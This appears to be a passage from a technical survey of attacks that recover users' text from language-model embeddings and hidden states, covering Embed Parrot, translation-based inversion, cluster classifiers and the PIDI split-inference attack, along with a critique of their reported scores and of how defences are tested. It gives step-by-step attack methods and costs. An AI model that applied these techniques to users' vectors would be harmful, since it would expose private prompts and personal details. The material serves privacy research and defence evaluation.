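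This control changed a conclusion in Tragoudaras and colleagues' study. They replaced the names in sentences with placeholders, embedded the result, and tested whether the embedding still revealed the original names, which the embedding model had seen in training. With one embedding model, their attacker gave the original sentences a mean log-likelihood 8.9% better than that of versions with substitute names. Without the embedding, the gap was 12.6%, so the 8.9% gap couldn't be evidence of a leak. When they scored only the hidden words, the gap was 28.2% with the embedding and 1.9% without it, which is much better evidence of a leak.

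Nearest-neighbour retrieval is a useful baseline that needs no inversion model. The attacker computes vectors for a large collection of their own texts and returns the text whose vector is closest to the victim's. If this does about as well as the inversion model, the model may only be recognising texts like those in its training data. That would still be a privacy problem for users who send standard requests, but the result would provide little evidence about the risk to unusual requests.

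Results also need to be broken down by length and type of text, because an average can hide the effects of both. Seputis and colleagues tested an inversion model trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens and found that it recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly. Vec2text's developers had reported 60.9% with a model trained for that length, so a low score may only mean that the attacker trained on the wrong lengths. The model trained on longer passages had a token F1 of 80.5% on unfamiliar texts about climate change and 84.9% on familiar web passages of almost the same length. On three unfamiliar collections with texts of about 127 tokens, its F1 was only 43% to 44%. Length seems to have mattered more than topic here, although the longer texts also differed in subject.

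### Sampling error and repeated training

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, recovered 47.4% of 800 short health-related requests exactly from a commercial model's embeddings. If the requests are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.474 \times 0.526}{800}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 44% to 51%. With 100 requests the margin would be nearly 10 points. The formula treats the requests as independent, so it gives too narrow an interval if many are near-copies, such as questions that begin "What are the symptoms of".

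The margin also leaves out differences between training runs. Elaasar and Lopes trained each inversion model once and did not run the no-vector, shuffled-vector or retrieval controls, so it is hard to know how much of the 47.4% depends on the vectors or how much it would vary between runs. Training with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, shows this variation. Reimers and Gurevych used ten seeds to compare two models on a similarity task. The models averaged 84.30 and 84.67, but the first model's scores varied by 0.76 between runs, so a single run of each could easily have reversed the ranking.

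Differences in set-up can matter even more. Seputis and colleagues reran vec2text on 1,000 texts with the developers' released weights and got an exact-match rate of 58.2%, while the original study reported 40.2%. BLEU was almost the same in both, at 83.6 and 83.9. Sampling error is about three points for each exact-match rate, so it cannot explain the 18-point gap. The original study left out some experimental details, which may account for the gap.

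### Testing a defence

A defence changes the vectors before they leave the user, for example by adding noise. An inversion model trained on unchanged vectors will often do badly on changed ones simply because they differ from its training data. An attacker who learns about the defence can apply it to the vectors of their own texts and retrain on the result, or account for it when searching for the matching text. This is called an adaptive attack, and a defence needs to withstand it. Seputis and colleagues tested noise and rounding against the released inversion models without retraining them, so their results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't respond to it.

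The test should also report how much the defence degrades performance, measured at the same setting as the protection. Otherwise a paper could report privacy under strong noise and accuracy under weak noise. When Fan and colleagues added noise to hidden states from a small Qwen3 model, their attack's precision was 94.5% at a variance of 0.1 and 3.6% at a variance of 1. But at a variance of 1, the accuracy of the server's part of the model also collapsed, so no user would choose that setting.

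The relevant cost depends on the use. For a search engine it is how well the system still ranks documents, and for an assistant it might be the share of questions it answers correctly. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. A defence that raises perplexity has damaged the model. Testers have to report delay separately, because perplexity doesn't measure it and some defences leave the answers intact but make them too slow to be useful.

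A successful attack proves that the vectors contain the text in a usable form, but the failure of one attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because the attack may just be a bad one. Fan and colleagues set half the values in each hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to zero, then ran several attacks. A trained inversion model, based on Luo and colleagues' method, had an average precision and recall of 18.6%. Fan and colleagues' own attack, which uses Qwen3's weights to search for a matching input, reached 96.6%. Anyone who had tried only the inversion model might have concluded that zeroing the values protected the user. The inversion model scored only 43.1% even without a defence, so testers should always report the undefended score.

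Better evidence would be that several different adaptive attacks work well without the defence but do no better than the shuffled-vector control with it. The target is that control's score rather than zero, because an attacker can always guess words like "patient" and "takes". The sample must also be large enough to support the claim. If an attack recovers none of 800 texts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.37% at 95% confidence, because $(1 - 0.0037)^{800} \approx 0.05$. For a service that handles a million prompts a day, that rate would mean up to about 3,700 complete recoveries daily. The number could be higher if the attacker can check each answer by running it through the model and keeps trying until it matches.

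## Training a transformer to undo deep layers: the Embed Parrot study

In May 2024, Wan and three colleagues at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group published an early attempt to invert the hidden states of large chat models. They attacked the chat version of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and ChatGLM-6B, an open bilingual model with 28. Two simple methods recovered much of the text from early layers but little from late ones, so they trained a network, Embed Parrot, to convert late hidden states back into input embeddings. They also proposed a frequency-based defence against it. Embed Parrot raised F1 from 26 to about 62 on Llama2-7B and from 40 to about 69 on ChatGLM-6B. The paper's tables contain several mistakes, which make the exact scores unreliable but don't overturn the main result.

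### Two methods that need no training

Base Embed Inversion uses the model's output head, the matrix $W_U$ that normally turns the final hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry. The attacker applies it to a hidden state from any layer $l$ and takes the token with the highest score:

$$\hat{x}_t = \arg\max_{v} \; u_v \cdot h_t^{(l)}$$

where $u_v$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $v$. (Wan and colleagues also apply a softmax, but that never changes which score is highest.)

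The drawback is that the output head predicts the next token instead of identifying the current one. Given the final state at "has" in "Anna has asthma", it returns the model's guess at the word after "has", so at the last layer Base Embed Inversion is ordinary next-token prediction. If the guess is "asthma", the F1 score still goes up, because F1 ignores position. The score therefore depends partly on how predictable the text is.

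Wan and colleagues liken Base Embed Inversion to an earlier attack on output probabilities. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao, Chiu, Shmatikov and Rush, 2023) reconstructed prompts from a model's next-token probabilities, and recovered 27% of prompts to Llama-2 7B exactly. The probabilities of unlikely tokens carry a lot of information about the preceding text. Base Embed Inversion is a much weaker attack because it keeps only the top token at each position and discards the other 31,999 scores.

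Hotmap Embed Inversion compares the hidden state with the input embeddings instead. It picks the token whose embedding $w_v$ points in the direction closest to that of the hidden state, as measured by cosine similarity:

$$\hat{x}_t = \arg\max_{v} \; \frac{w_v \cdot h_t^{(l)}}{\lVert w_v \rVert \, \lVert h_t^{(l)} \rVert}$$

In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of two numbers, the state for "asthma" starts as that token's embedding, (3, 4). The early layers add (1, −1), giving (4, 3), and the later layers add (−9, 9), giving (−5, 12).

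| Token | Input embedding | Cosine with early state (4, 3) | Cosine with late state (−5, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 0) | 0.80 | −0.38 |
| has | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| asthma | (3, 4) | **0.96** | 0.51 |

Hotmap correctly picks "asthma" from the early state, where $(3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. From the late state it wrongly picks "has". The token may still be recoverable from the late state, though. An attacker who knew that the later layers had added (−9, 9) could subtract it and get the right answer. In a real model the addition depends on the token and its context, so the attacker would have to estimate it, which Hotmap doesn't do.

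### How the scores change with depth

Wan and colleagues ran both methods on every fifth layer. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Layer | Llama2-7B, Base | Llama2-7B, Hotmap | ChatGLM-6B, Base | ChatGLM-6B, Hotmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 85.07 | 70.75 | 99.94 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 73.44 | 68.56 | 96.46 |
| 10 | 2.46 | 65.39 | 67.31 | 93.94 |
| 15 | 3.25 | 61.73 | 74.10 | 91.23 |
| 20 | 13.10 | 53.50 | 65.38 | 60.68 |
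| 25 | 18.10 | 39.30 | 49.49 | 51.78 |
| 30 | 20.41 | 26.08 | – | – |
| Last | 23.01 | 16.67 | 39.19 | 40.23 |

Hotmap's score declines steadily with depth on Llama2-7B. On ChatGLM-6B it stays above 90 up to layer 15, then drops by 30 points within five layers. Such a crude method can work because a hidden state in an early layer depends mostly on its own token. Luo and colleagues compared two sentences that differed only in one word, "dog" or "cat". After the first layer of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, the vectors differed far more at that word than at any later position. They also found early layers easier to invert than later ones in their attacks.

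Base Embed Inversion gets better with depth on Llama2-7B and worse on ChatGLM-6B. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the models' different architectures without saying which difference matters. The output head is a likely candidate. Llama 2 has separate matrices for its input embeddings and its output head, so applying the head to an input embedding gives nearly random tokens. The scores rise in later layers because the hidden states turn into predictions of the next token, and some of those predictions match words elsewhere in the text. On ChatGLM-6B, Base Embed Inversion has a ROUGE-1 of 100 at layer 0, as expected if the model used the same matrix for both. If this explanation is right, the rise on Llama2-7B is poor evidence that its late layers reveal more of the prompt.

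Hotmap's scores at layer 0 on Llama2-7B are also unexpectedly low, with an F1 of 85.07 and a ROUGE-1 of 65.22. Wan and colleagues define the layer-0 states as the input embeddings. Each input embedding has a cosine similarity of 1 with its own row in the embedding table, so Hotmap should recover every token. Perhaps the researchers lost some words when they turned the tokens back into text or scored the result, but they don't mention the problem in the paper. Something similar may have happened with Base Embed Inversion on ChatGLM-6B, which has a ROUGE-1 of 100 at layer 0 but an F1 of 70.75.

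### Does fine-tuning make text easier to recover?

Models often behave differently on their training data, so Wan and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model on some text makes that text easier to recover. They fine-tuned both models with LoRA on a dataset of financial text, then ran the two untrained methods on the same data. They did not run Embed Parrot on the fine-tuned models.

After fine-tuning, the clearest change on ChatGLM-6B was at the last layer, where F1 rose from 39.19 to 51.21 for Base Embed Inversion and from 40.23 to 50.34 for Hotmap. Hotmap also gained about seven points at layer 20. On Llama2-7B, the last layer became much harder to invert, with F1 falling from 23.01 to 4.84 for Base Embed Inversion and from 16.67 to 4.67 for Hotmap. Wan and colleagues write that fine-tuning hurt almost all of Llama2-7B's layers, but no F1 score changed by more than two points up to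 layer 25.

The changes at the end may be large because fine-tuning mostly altered what the models predict next. Wan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is of limited use to an attacker and that its effect depends on the architecture. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of architecture, because they fine-tuned the feed-forward networks in ChatGLM-6B and the attention matrices in Llama2-7B. They also didn't test similar text from outside the fine-tuning data, so the gains on ChatGLM-6B might not come from the model having seen those particular sentences.

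On both models, the layer-0 scores for all four of Wan and colleagues' measures are identical before and after fine-tuning. That makes sense if layer 0 is the embedding table, which LoRA left unchanged, and if both runs used the same texts. It rules out the simplest explanation for the imperfect layer-0 Hotmap score, that "layer 0" meant the output of the first transformer layer.

### How Embed Parrot works

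Embed Parrot applies Song and Raghunathan's idea of mapping back to the input vectors to every token position, with a large transformer in place of their linear map. An attack has five steps:

1. The attacker runs their own texts through the target model and saves two vectors for each token, its input embedding $h_t^{(0)}$ and its hidden state $h_t^{(l)}$ at the layer under attack.
2. A linear input adapter converts each hidden state from the target model's width, 4,096 numbers, to the 1,600 numbers that GPT-2 XL uses.
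3. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model from OpenAI, processes the whole sequence of converted states.
4. A linear output adapter converts each result back to 4,096 numbers, which gives an estimate $\hat{h}_t^{(0)}$ of the token's input embedding.
5. The attacker looks up the nearest token for each estimate, using Hotmap or Base Embed Inversion.

The network trains on the attacker's own texts, and the attacker then applies it to the victim's hidden states. Wan and colleagues first write the goal as minimising the distance between the estimated and true embeddings, but they say the loss they used was based on cosine similarity. In effect, training tries to maximise

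$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\!\big(\hat{h}_t^{(0)},\, h_t^{(0)}\big)$$

This suits a Hotmap lookup, which also ignores a vector's length. The paper doesn't say which lookup produced its results, but for Llama2-7B it was presumably Hotmap, since Base Embed Inversion has an F1 of 0.17 even on the true input embeddings.

GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its estimate for each token can use only the hidden states up to that position. Later states also contain some information about earlier tokens, which a network that reads in both directions could use. Wan and colleagues tried such networks at a similar size and report that the left-to-right design generally did best, but they don't give the scores.

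In some runs, the researchers tried to push Embed Parrot towards fluent text by adding a second term to the loss, the perplexity that a language model assigns to the reconstructed sentence. They took the perplexity from ChatGLM-6B in one version and from Llama2-7B in another, and tested both on Llama2-7B's hidden states. Both made the results slightly worse. On financial questions, for example, ROUGE-1 fell from 65.99 to 65.16 and 64.98. The only improvement they point to is in Sentence-BERT similarity on Wikipedia passages of more than 512 tokens, which rose from 37.57 to 42.06 with ChatGLM-6B's perplexity, but the test set had only a few passages that long.

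Wan and colleagues suspect that their texts were too short for perplexity to be informative. There may also be a technical reason. If the perplexity depends on the tokens from the lookup, a small change in an estimated vector usually leaves the nearest token, and therefore the perplexity, unchanged. Training then gets no signal about which way to adjust the network. The paper doesn't explain how it dealt with this.

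### Data and results

Wan and colleagues used three datasets. Two come from FinGPT, an open-source project for financial language models. One has 76,800 lines of text for sentiment analysis, and the other has 17,100 lines of questions and answers. The third dataset is Wikitext, with 44,800 lines from Wikipedia. They shuffled each dataset and set aside 20% for testing, which gives about 15,400, 3,400 and 9,000 test texts respectively. They don't report removing repeated lines first, so some test texts could also have been in the training data.

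They trained one version of Embed Parrot for layer 28 of ChatGLM-6B, its last, and another for layer 30 of Llama2-7B. Both trained on the financial sentiment data. The other two datasets therefore show how well the attack works on text that differs from what the attacker has. These are the scores without the perplexity term:

| Test data | Model | F1 | ROUGE-1 | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
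| Financial sentiment | ChatGLM-6B | 68.84 | 76.96 | 76.65 |
| Financial sentiment | Llama2-7B | 61.69 | 67.30 | 71.47 |
| Financial questions | ChatGLM-6B | 69.62 | 75.08 | 76.10 |
| Financial questions | Llama2-7B | 62.48 | 65.99 | 68.85 |
| Wikitext | ChatGLM-6B | 67.24 | 40.08 | 65.45 |
| Wikitext | Llama2-7B | 63.55 | 66.03 | 60.46 |

Moving from the sentiment data to the financial questions barely changed the results, and F1 rose slightly. An attacker who knows only that the victim works in finance could therefore do about as well as one with matching text. The averages in the Wikitext rows are misleading because they make the attack appear to carry over to unrelated subjects as well.

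Text length mattered more for ChatGLM-6B than for Llama2-7B. On the sentiment data, ChatGLM-6B's F1 rose from 49.26 on texts of fewer than 8 tokens to 75.43 on texts of 64 to 127 tokens, then fell to 61.75 above 256 tokens. Llama2-7B's F1 was 66.49 on the shortest texts, about 60 in the middle and 51.40 on the longest, though its Sentence-BERT similarity was highest on the longest texts, at 79.04. Wan and colleagues infer that Embed Parrot's wrong tokens tend to be close in meaning to the right ones, such as "Person" for "People". That may be true of many ordinary words, but Sentence-BERT scores do not reliably show whether names or amounts of money were recovered correctly.

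### Mislabelled scores and mixed datasets

Wan and colleagues report the same three Embed Parrot scores for ChatGLM-6B in two places but label them differently. Their main comparison table gives F1 as 75.08, ROUGE-1 as 75.02 and ROUGE-L as 69.62. Their more detailed results give ROUGE-1 as 75.08, ROUGE-L as 75.02 and F1 as 69.62. The labels for the Llama2-7B scores differ in the same way.

The breakdown by length supports the labels in the detailed results over those in the main table. On the financial questions, Llama2-7B's F1 is between 59.61 and 65.71 in every length group, so its average can't be the 65.99 that the main table implies. Its ROUGE-L is never below 65.22, so that average can't be 62.48. The labels in the detailed results fit all of these ranges. The often-cited scores of about 75 on ChatGLM-6B and 66 on Llama2-7B are therefore ROUGE-1, and the corresponding F1 scores are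 about 70 and 62.

The main table also seems to mix two datasets. Embed Parrot's scores are for the financial questions, but the untrained methods' scores match the "before" scores in the fine-tuning test, which used the sentiment data. On the sentiment data alone, Hotmap has an F1 of 26.08 and Embed Parrot 61.69 at layer 30 of Llama2-7B, and they have 40.23 and 68.84 at the last layer of ChatGLM-6B. These gains of 36 and 29 points are only about a point smaller than those in the main table, so the apparent mistake hardly matters.

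The paper makes another error when it states that the score on ChatGLM-6B rose from 0.54 to 0.75. The best ROUGE-1 of the untrained methods on the original model was 0.43. The 0.54 appears to come from the fine-tuned model, so the paper understates Embed Parrot's improvement.

The unexplained errors at layer 0 are more serious because they affect what the Llama2-7B scores mean. Embed Parrot is trained to reproduce the layer-0 vectors, so a perfect version followed by a Hotmap lookup should match Hotmap's layer-0 scores of 85.07 for F1 and 65.22 for ROUGE-1. On the same kind of text, Embed Parrot's F1 was well below Hotmap's, at 61.69, but its ROUGE-1 was slightly higher, at 67.30. That shouldn't happen if Wan and colleagues decoded and scored both sets of results the same way.

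The figures 62 and 67 therefore don't give the percentage of tokens that Embed Parrot recovered from Llama2-7B, which could be higher. Wan and colleagues don't report token accuracy, which would measure that percentage. They also don't report exact match, so it is unclear whether the attack recovered any long text in full.

### What the Wikitext averages hide

On Llama2-7B, Embed Parrot had an average ROUGE-1 of 66.03 on Wikitext, about the same as on the financial data it was trained for. The breakdown by length tells a different story:

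| Tokens in text | Llama2-7B, ROUGE-1 | Llama2-7B, F1 | Llama2-7B, Sentence-BERT | ChatGLM-6B, ROUGE-1 | ChatGLM-6B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | 98.58 | 98.58 | 98.87 | 39.41 | 25.86 |
| 8–15 | 47.69 | 47.11 | 52.53 | 46.53 | 38.64 |
| 16–31 | 49.78 | 47.40 | 48.19 | 57.94 | 48.86 |
| 32–63 | 50.66 | 46.26 | 40.90 | 66.38 | 54.28 |
| 64–127 | 48.29 | 43.16 | 33.84 | 65.81 | 55.07 |
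| 128–255 | 49.35 | 43.91 | 33.14 | 67.29 | 57.12 |
| 256–511 | 48.79 | 43.38 | 33.23 | 68.06 | 58.13 |
| 512–1,023 | 48.89 | 43.48 | 37.57 | – | – |

For Llama2-7B, recovery was nearly perfect on the shortest texts, but ROUGE-1 was only 48 to 51 on longer texts. The two versions with a perplexity term show the same pattern. If the longer texts averaged about 49, the shortest ones must have made up roughly a third of the test set for the overall average to reach 66.

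Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama2-7B memorised Wikitext during its original training and that short texts contain less to interfere with recovery, but neither idea explains why the score halves between 7 tokens and 8. A simpler possibility is that many of the short texts were trivial. The raw Wikitext files put section headings and blank lines on their own lines, and the paper doesn't mention removing them. F1, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are also identical to two decimals in this group, which would be surprising for ordinary phrases but expected if almost every text was either completely right or completely wrong.

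On Llama2-7B, the Wikitext result relevant to an attacker who wants real sentences is a ROUGE-1 of about 49, compared with about 67 on the financial data. Similarity of meaning fell to about 33 on most of the longer texts, compared with above 70 on financial text. Training on text from the wrong subject therefore made Embed Parrot considerably worse on this model.

The average scores for ChatGLM-6B are inconsistent with the scores for each length group. The average F1 is 67.24, but the highest for any group is 58.13. The average Sentence-BERT similarity is 65.45, but the highest for any group is 53.14. An average can't be higher than every value that goes into it, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong. Wan and colleagues explain the high F1 by saying that Embed Parrot recovers words similar in meaning to the originals, but F1 doesn't count similar words as matches.

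ChatGLM-6B's average ROUGE-1 of 40.08 on Wikitext is possible only if at least nine tenths of the texts had fewer than 8 tokens, whereas the Llama2-7B results imply that about a third did. The two models' tokenizers split text differently, but probably not by enough to explain this gap. The average ROUGE-1 is far higher on Llama2-7B than on ChatGLM-6B, but in the breakdown by text length, ChatGLM-6B has the higher ROUGE-1 in every group from 16 tokens up to its limit of 512.

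### Whether the attack needs such a large network

Wan and colleagues compare Embed Parrot only with methods that involve no training. Any trained network can learn something about how a layer changes its inputs, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from using a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer. The obvious comparison would be a single linear map trained on the same data, as in Song and Raghunathan's attack. A linear map also recovered many of the tokens in the 2026 work on translating key-value caches. That work used different vectors and models, but its result suggests that a much smaller network might achieve most of Embed Parrot's improvement.

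GPT-2 XL may also have guessed some words, which is easier in financial headlines because they have a limited vocabulary and repeat the same phrases. Wan and colleagues didn't measure this effect with a shuffled-vector control. Guessing is unlikely to explain most of an F1 above 60, especially on questions from a dataset the network never trained on, but it could explain a good part of the ROUGE-1 of about 49 on longer Wikipedia passages.

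### One layer per model

Wan and colleagues attacked only one layer of each model. They chose a layer that was hard for the untrained methods and assumed that Embed Parrot would do even better on earlier layers, but acknowledged that they hadn't tested this. They also described Embed Parrot's design as relatively simple and planned to train it on more data.

If a split-inference provider has all the weights, there is a good argument that cutting the model before layer 30 protects the user no better than cutting it at layer 30. The provider has to run the remaining layers to produce an answer, so it still gets the layer-30 states and can apply the same Embed Parrot to them. An earlier cut also gives the provider states from which even Hotmap can recover some of the text.

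The argument doesn't apply to someone who sees only one late layer, such as an outside auditor or a volunteer who hosts the end of a shared model, so the late-layer results matter directly to them. The results also matter to a user who is considering keeping more layers on their own device for privacy, because they show that splitting the model near its end still exposes much of the text.

A small test by Cunningham seems to support having the user run more layers. A simple trained network recovered about 59% of tokens when the user ran two layers of Mistral 7B, 44% with four and 35% with eight. But the test set had only 221 tokens, and results varied by about 10 points between runs. The decline may also reflect the weakness of a small network trained on fewer than 900 examples. Stronger attacks with access to the weights lose far less accuracy with depth. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based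 Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered at least 99.7% of prompts exactly at every layer they tested, up to layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B.

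## Learned inversion without the model's weights or matching data

An attacker without a model's weights can still train an inversion model on pairs of texts and hidden states that they collect as an ordinary user. Embed Parrot also needed the target model's input embeddings. Later attacks don't need these because they predict the text itself.

Training takes time, but running the trained model is fast. *Inverting the Hidden* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a small trained network with the search method of Nikolaou and colleagues on the same hidden states. The network took about 11 milliseconds per token, and the search took 61 to 161 seconds. At those speeds, one attacker could recover about 7.7 million tokens a day with the network and at most about 1,400 with the search.

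InvBERT, which Kugler and colleagues published in 2021, is the forerunner of these attacks. Copyright prevents archives from sharing many literary texts, so some researchers hoped to share BERT's vector for each token instead. Kugler and colleagues found that anyone who had these vectors and could run the encoder on their own text, even without access to its weights, could train a decoder to recover the original text accurately enough to violate copyright.

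### Translating hidden states into text

Dong and colleagues treat hidden states as a foreign language and train a translation model to turn them into text. They use T5-base, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. T5-base works with vectors of 768 numbers, while the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model have 4,096, so a projection module first converts each state to T5's width. The module also learns to make the states more like the encoder's usual inputs. It improved F1 by 32.81% on the middle layer of GPT-2.

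In their analysis, the attack looks for the text $x$ that best explains the observed states $h$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \; p(h \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The first factor depends on the victim's model. The second is the inversion model's estimate, learned from its training data, of how likely each text is in general. If the attacker's surrogate data differ from the victim's text, the inversion model starts from the wrong estimates.

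Dong and colleagues tested this attack only on middle layers, such as layer 16 of 32. They trained it on either Instruction-2M, which has about two million short instructions, or NoRobots, which has 9,485 general-purpose examples of up to 3,384 tokens. The table gives their results in percent.

| Victim's model | Training text | Test text | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-2M | Instruction-2M, 26 tokens on average | 96.87 | 61.38 |
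| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-2M | NoRobots, 89 tokens on average | 65.76 | 13.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-2M | Synthetic system prompts, 177 tokens on average | 72.90 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | NoRobots | Mental-health questions | 88.77 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | NoRobots | Long mental-health questions | 90.75 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | NoRobots | Long coding prompts | 60.44 | 0 |

They also report an F1 of 81.6 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens, so the attack can recover most of the words in a long prompt. On short instructions like those it was trained on, the attack did better than their white-box search on a middle layer of Llama 2.

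Dong and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the other two short datasets partly to length. But the NoRobots texts are half as long as the system prompts and still had a lower F1, so the kind of text must matter too. Surrogate data can work even if it is only loosely similar to the target text. NoRobots covers general topics, but using it as surrogate data was enough to recover most of the words in people's descriptions of their mental-health problems.

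With the 8-billion-parameter models, the attack produced nothing meaningful on coding prompts, and longer training didn't help much. In one failure, the inversion model replaced most of a database table with markers for unknown tokens. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to the mismatch in training data, but T5 may be part of the problem. Its vocabulary has no entries for curly brackets or line breaks, so it couldn't write most code accurately even with perfect surrogate data. Code is still vulnerable to their white-box attack, which recovered similar coding prompts with an F1 above 90.

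The errors also differ from those of a search. T5 generates fluent text with no fixed length, and it sometimes leaves out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of a prompt. A missing sentence is hard for the attacker to notice because the rest still reads well.

The results also depend heavily on how the attacker trains the model. A maximum training length of 256 tokens worked best on the smaller models, but on the 70-billion-parameter model, cutting the maximum from 512 tokens to 256 lowered F1 on the mental-health questions from 90.75 to 55.56. A tester who tried only 256 tokens could therefore have underestimated the leak from the larger model by about 35 points.

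### Checking whether a private model has a public parent

Dong and colleagues test whether a private model derives from a public one, such as Llama 3, by training an autoencoder on the public model's hidden states. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a vector and then tries to reconstruct it. This one should reconstruct the hidden states of models derived from the public one well and those of unrelated models badly.

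They tested the method on 75 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, 70 models made by merging weights, 56 versions with small added matrices, and 13 models they classed as independent. The reconstruction errors of most descendants differed clearly from those of the independent models. An ensemble of three autoencoders, one each for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, identified a model's family almost perfectly. The boundary of a family is less clear, because their list of independent models includes a version of Llama 3.1, which they treat as a descendant of Llama 3 in the next experiment.

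Knowing the private model's family helped their search attack less than one might expect. They trained Llama 3 to imitate the private model's hidden states, then ran the search on the imitation. On mental-health questions, this reached an F1 of 43.35 against a medical version of Llama 3 and 30.76 against Llama 3.1. Without the imitation training, Llama 3 gave 32.12 and 27.53. The search must find an input embedding precisely enough to identify the right token, so small differences between the models lead it to wrong tokens.

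The translation model was much more robust to such differences. Dong and colleagues trained it on the states of Llama 3.1, applied it unchanged to those of Llama 3, and got an F1 of 78.56 on the mental-health questions. An attacker might therefore be able to train entirely on a public model, without ever querying the victim's private version. If so, organisations could not rely on secret fine-tuning to protect prompts, although this test covered only one pair of models.

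### Reading tokens from clusters

Luo and colleagues use a much simpler network, based on an observation about where hidden states lie. States for the same token form a cluster, whatever text the token appears in. In this report's notation, they write

$$h_t = g(x_t) + \epsilon(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $g$ depends on the current token and is much larger than $\epsilon$, the shift caused by earlier tokens. If this holds, an attacker can classify each state by itself, with one class for every vocabulary entry. The classifier is a six-layer feed-forward network that takes one hidden state and outputs a score for each token. It works on texts of any length, and a mistake on one token can't affect the next. It also can't skip a sentence, as T5 can.

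They propose three attacks, which differ in the text and queries available to the attacker.

An attacker with matching text and unlimited queries can train the classifier on hidden states from their own queries. About 200 examples of each token were enough. Accuracy was above 90% at every layer tested in Phi-3.5, Llama 3.2, GPT-2 and BERT.

When the text differs in kind from the classifier's training data, the main problem is missing vocabulary. A classifier trained on GPT-2's layer-32 states for Wikipedia text scored 98% on other Wikipedia text but only 61% on questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, because about a quarter of the tokens in the questions had never appeared in its training data. To fill these gaps, Luo and colleagues build 256 sequences of random tokens ending in each missing token, and collect the states. This works because the earlier tokens have little effect on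 the final token's state. It typically added 20 percentage points, which brought accuracy above 90% in most settings.

With no text at all and few queries, the attacker shuffles the whole vocabulary into random sequences and collects as little as one labelled state per token. The attack then has three steps:

1. It gives each of the victim's states the label of the nearest cluster, but only where one cluster is clearly closest.
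2. It trains a classifier on the enlarged set of labelled states and uses it to label more of the victim's, again keeping only confident answers.
3. For each remaining gap, it takes the five nearest tokens and uses a public language model such as GPT-2 to choose the one that best fits the context.

The table shows the percentage of tokens that the two harder attacks recovered at different depths. The tests with mismatched text use prompts containing names, dates and other personal details, while those with no text use Wikipedia.

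| Victim's model | Attacker's data | After first layer | Middle | After last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Mismatched text | 97.4 | 84.4 | 80.7 |
| Phi-3.5 | No text, 16 queries per token | 100.0 | 59.6 | 30.6 |
| Phi-3.5 | No text, 1 query per token | 92.1 | 40.4 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | Mismatched text | 92.1 | 89.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | No text, 16 queries per token | 95.0 | 70.1 | 33.4 |
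| Llama 3.2 | No text, 1 query per token | 87.5 | 51.2 | 12.7 |

Accuracy after the last layer is about 81%, lower than the headline figure of 90% but still enough to expose personal details. In one example from that layer of Llama 3.2, the attack recovered the name "Olena Henricksen" in full. In another, it recovered the date 7 November 1960, for which a version of vec2text gave 1 January 2020.

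Luo and colleagues describe the accuracy of the attack without any text as typically above 50%. It was above 50% in 44 of the 72 combinations of dataset, depth and query budget that they report for Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2. After the last layer, accuracy was only 13% to 48%, and the output at 13% is mostly gibberish.

Queries are cheap. Luo and colleagues estimated their cost for Phi-3.5 at the prices Google and OpenAI charged for their models in late 2024. Training with matching text would cost $3 to $6, and using the nonsense sequences would raise this to between $91 and $183. The attack without text would cost at most $1.28.

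The largest model in these tests had only 3.8 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues expect the attacks to work on larger models because they saw similar clusters in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but they didn't run the attacks on it. Fan and colleagues' version of this method did poorly on an undefended 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which is some reason for caution.

### Attacking a privately fine-tuned model from both ends

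Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, attack a design like Cunningham's, in which the user runs the first and last layers, but here the user has also fine-tuned them. The attacker is the provider, which lacks the fine-tuned weights but has the original weights of the whole model and a few texts similar to the victim's. This makes it stronger than the attackers above, who had no weights for the layers they were trying to invert.

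Their attack, PIDI, works as follows:

1. To guess the answer, the provider feeds the states that leave its own layers into the original version of the user's last layers, and reads off the tokens. This can work because fine-tuning has usually changed those layers only a little.
2. To guess the prompt, the provider trains an inversion model on 50 texts and applies it to the states that the user sends.
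3. The provider converts both guesses into input embeddings. It then adjusts the embeddings until the original version of the user's first layers turns them into states close to the ones it received.

The third step can correct the answer as well as the prompt, because the user's device runs each new token of the answer through its first layers and sends the result to the provider. Long texts make the adjustment harder, so PIDI works on 50 tokens at a time from left to right, holding earlier tokens fixed, and adjusts all the tokens together at the end.

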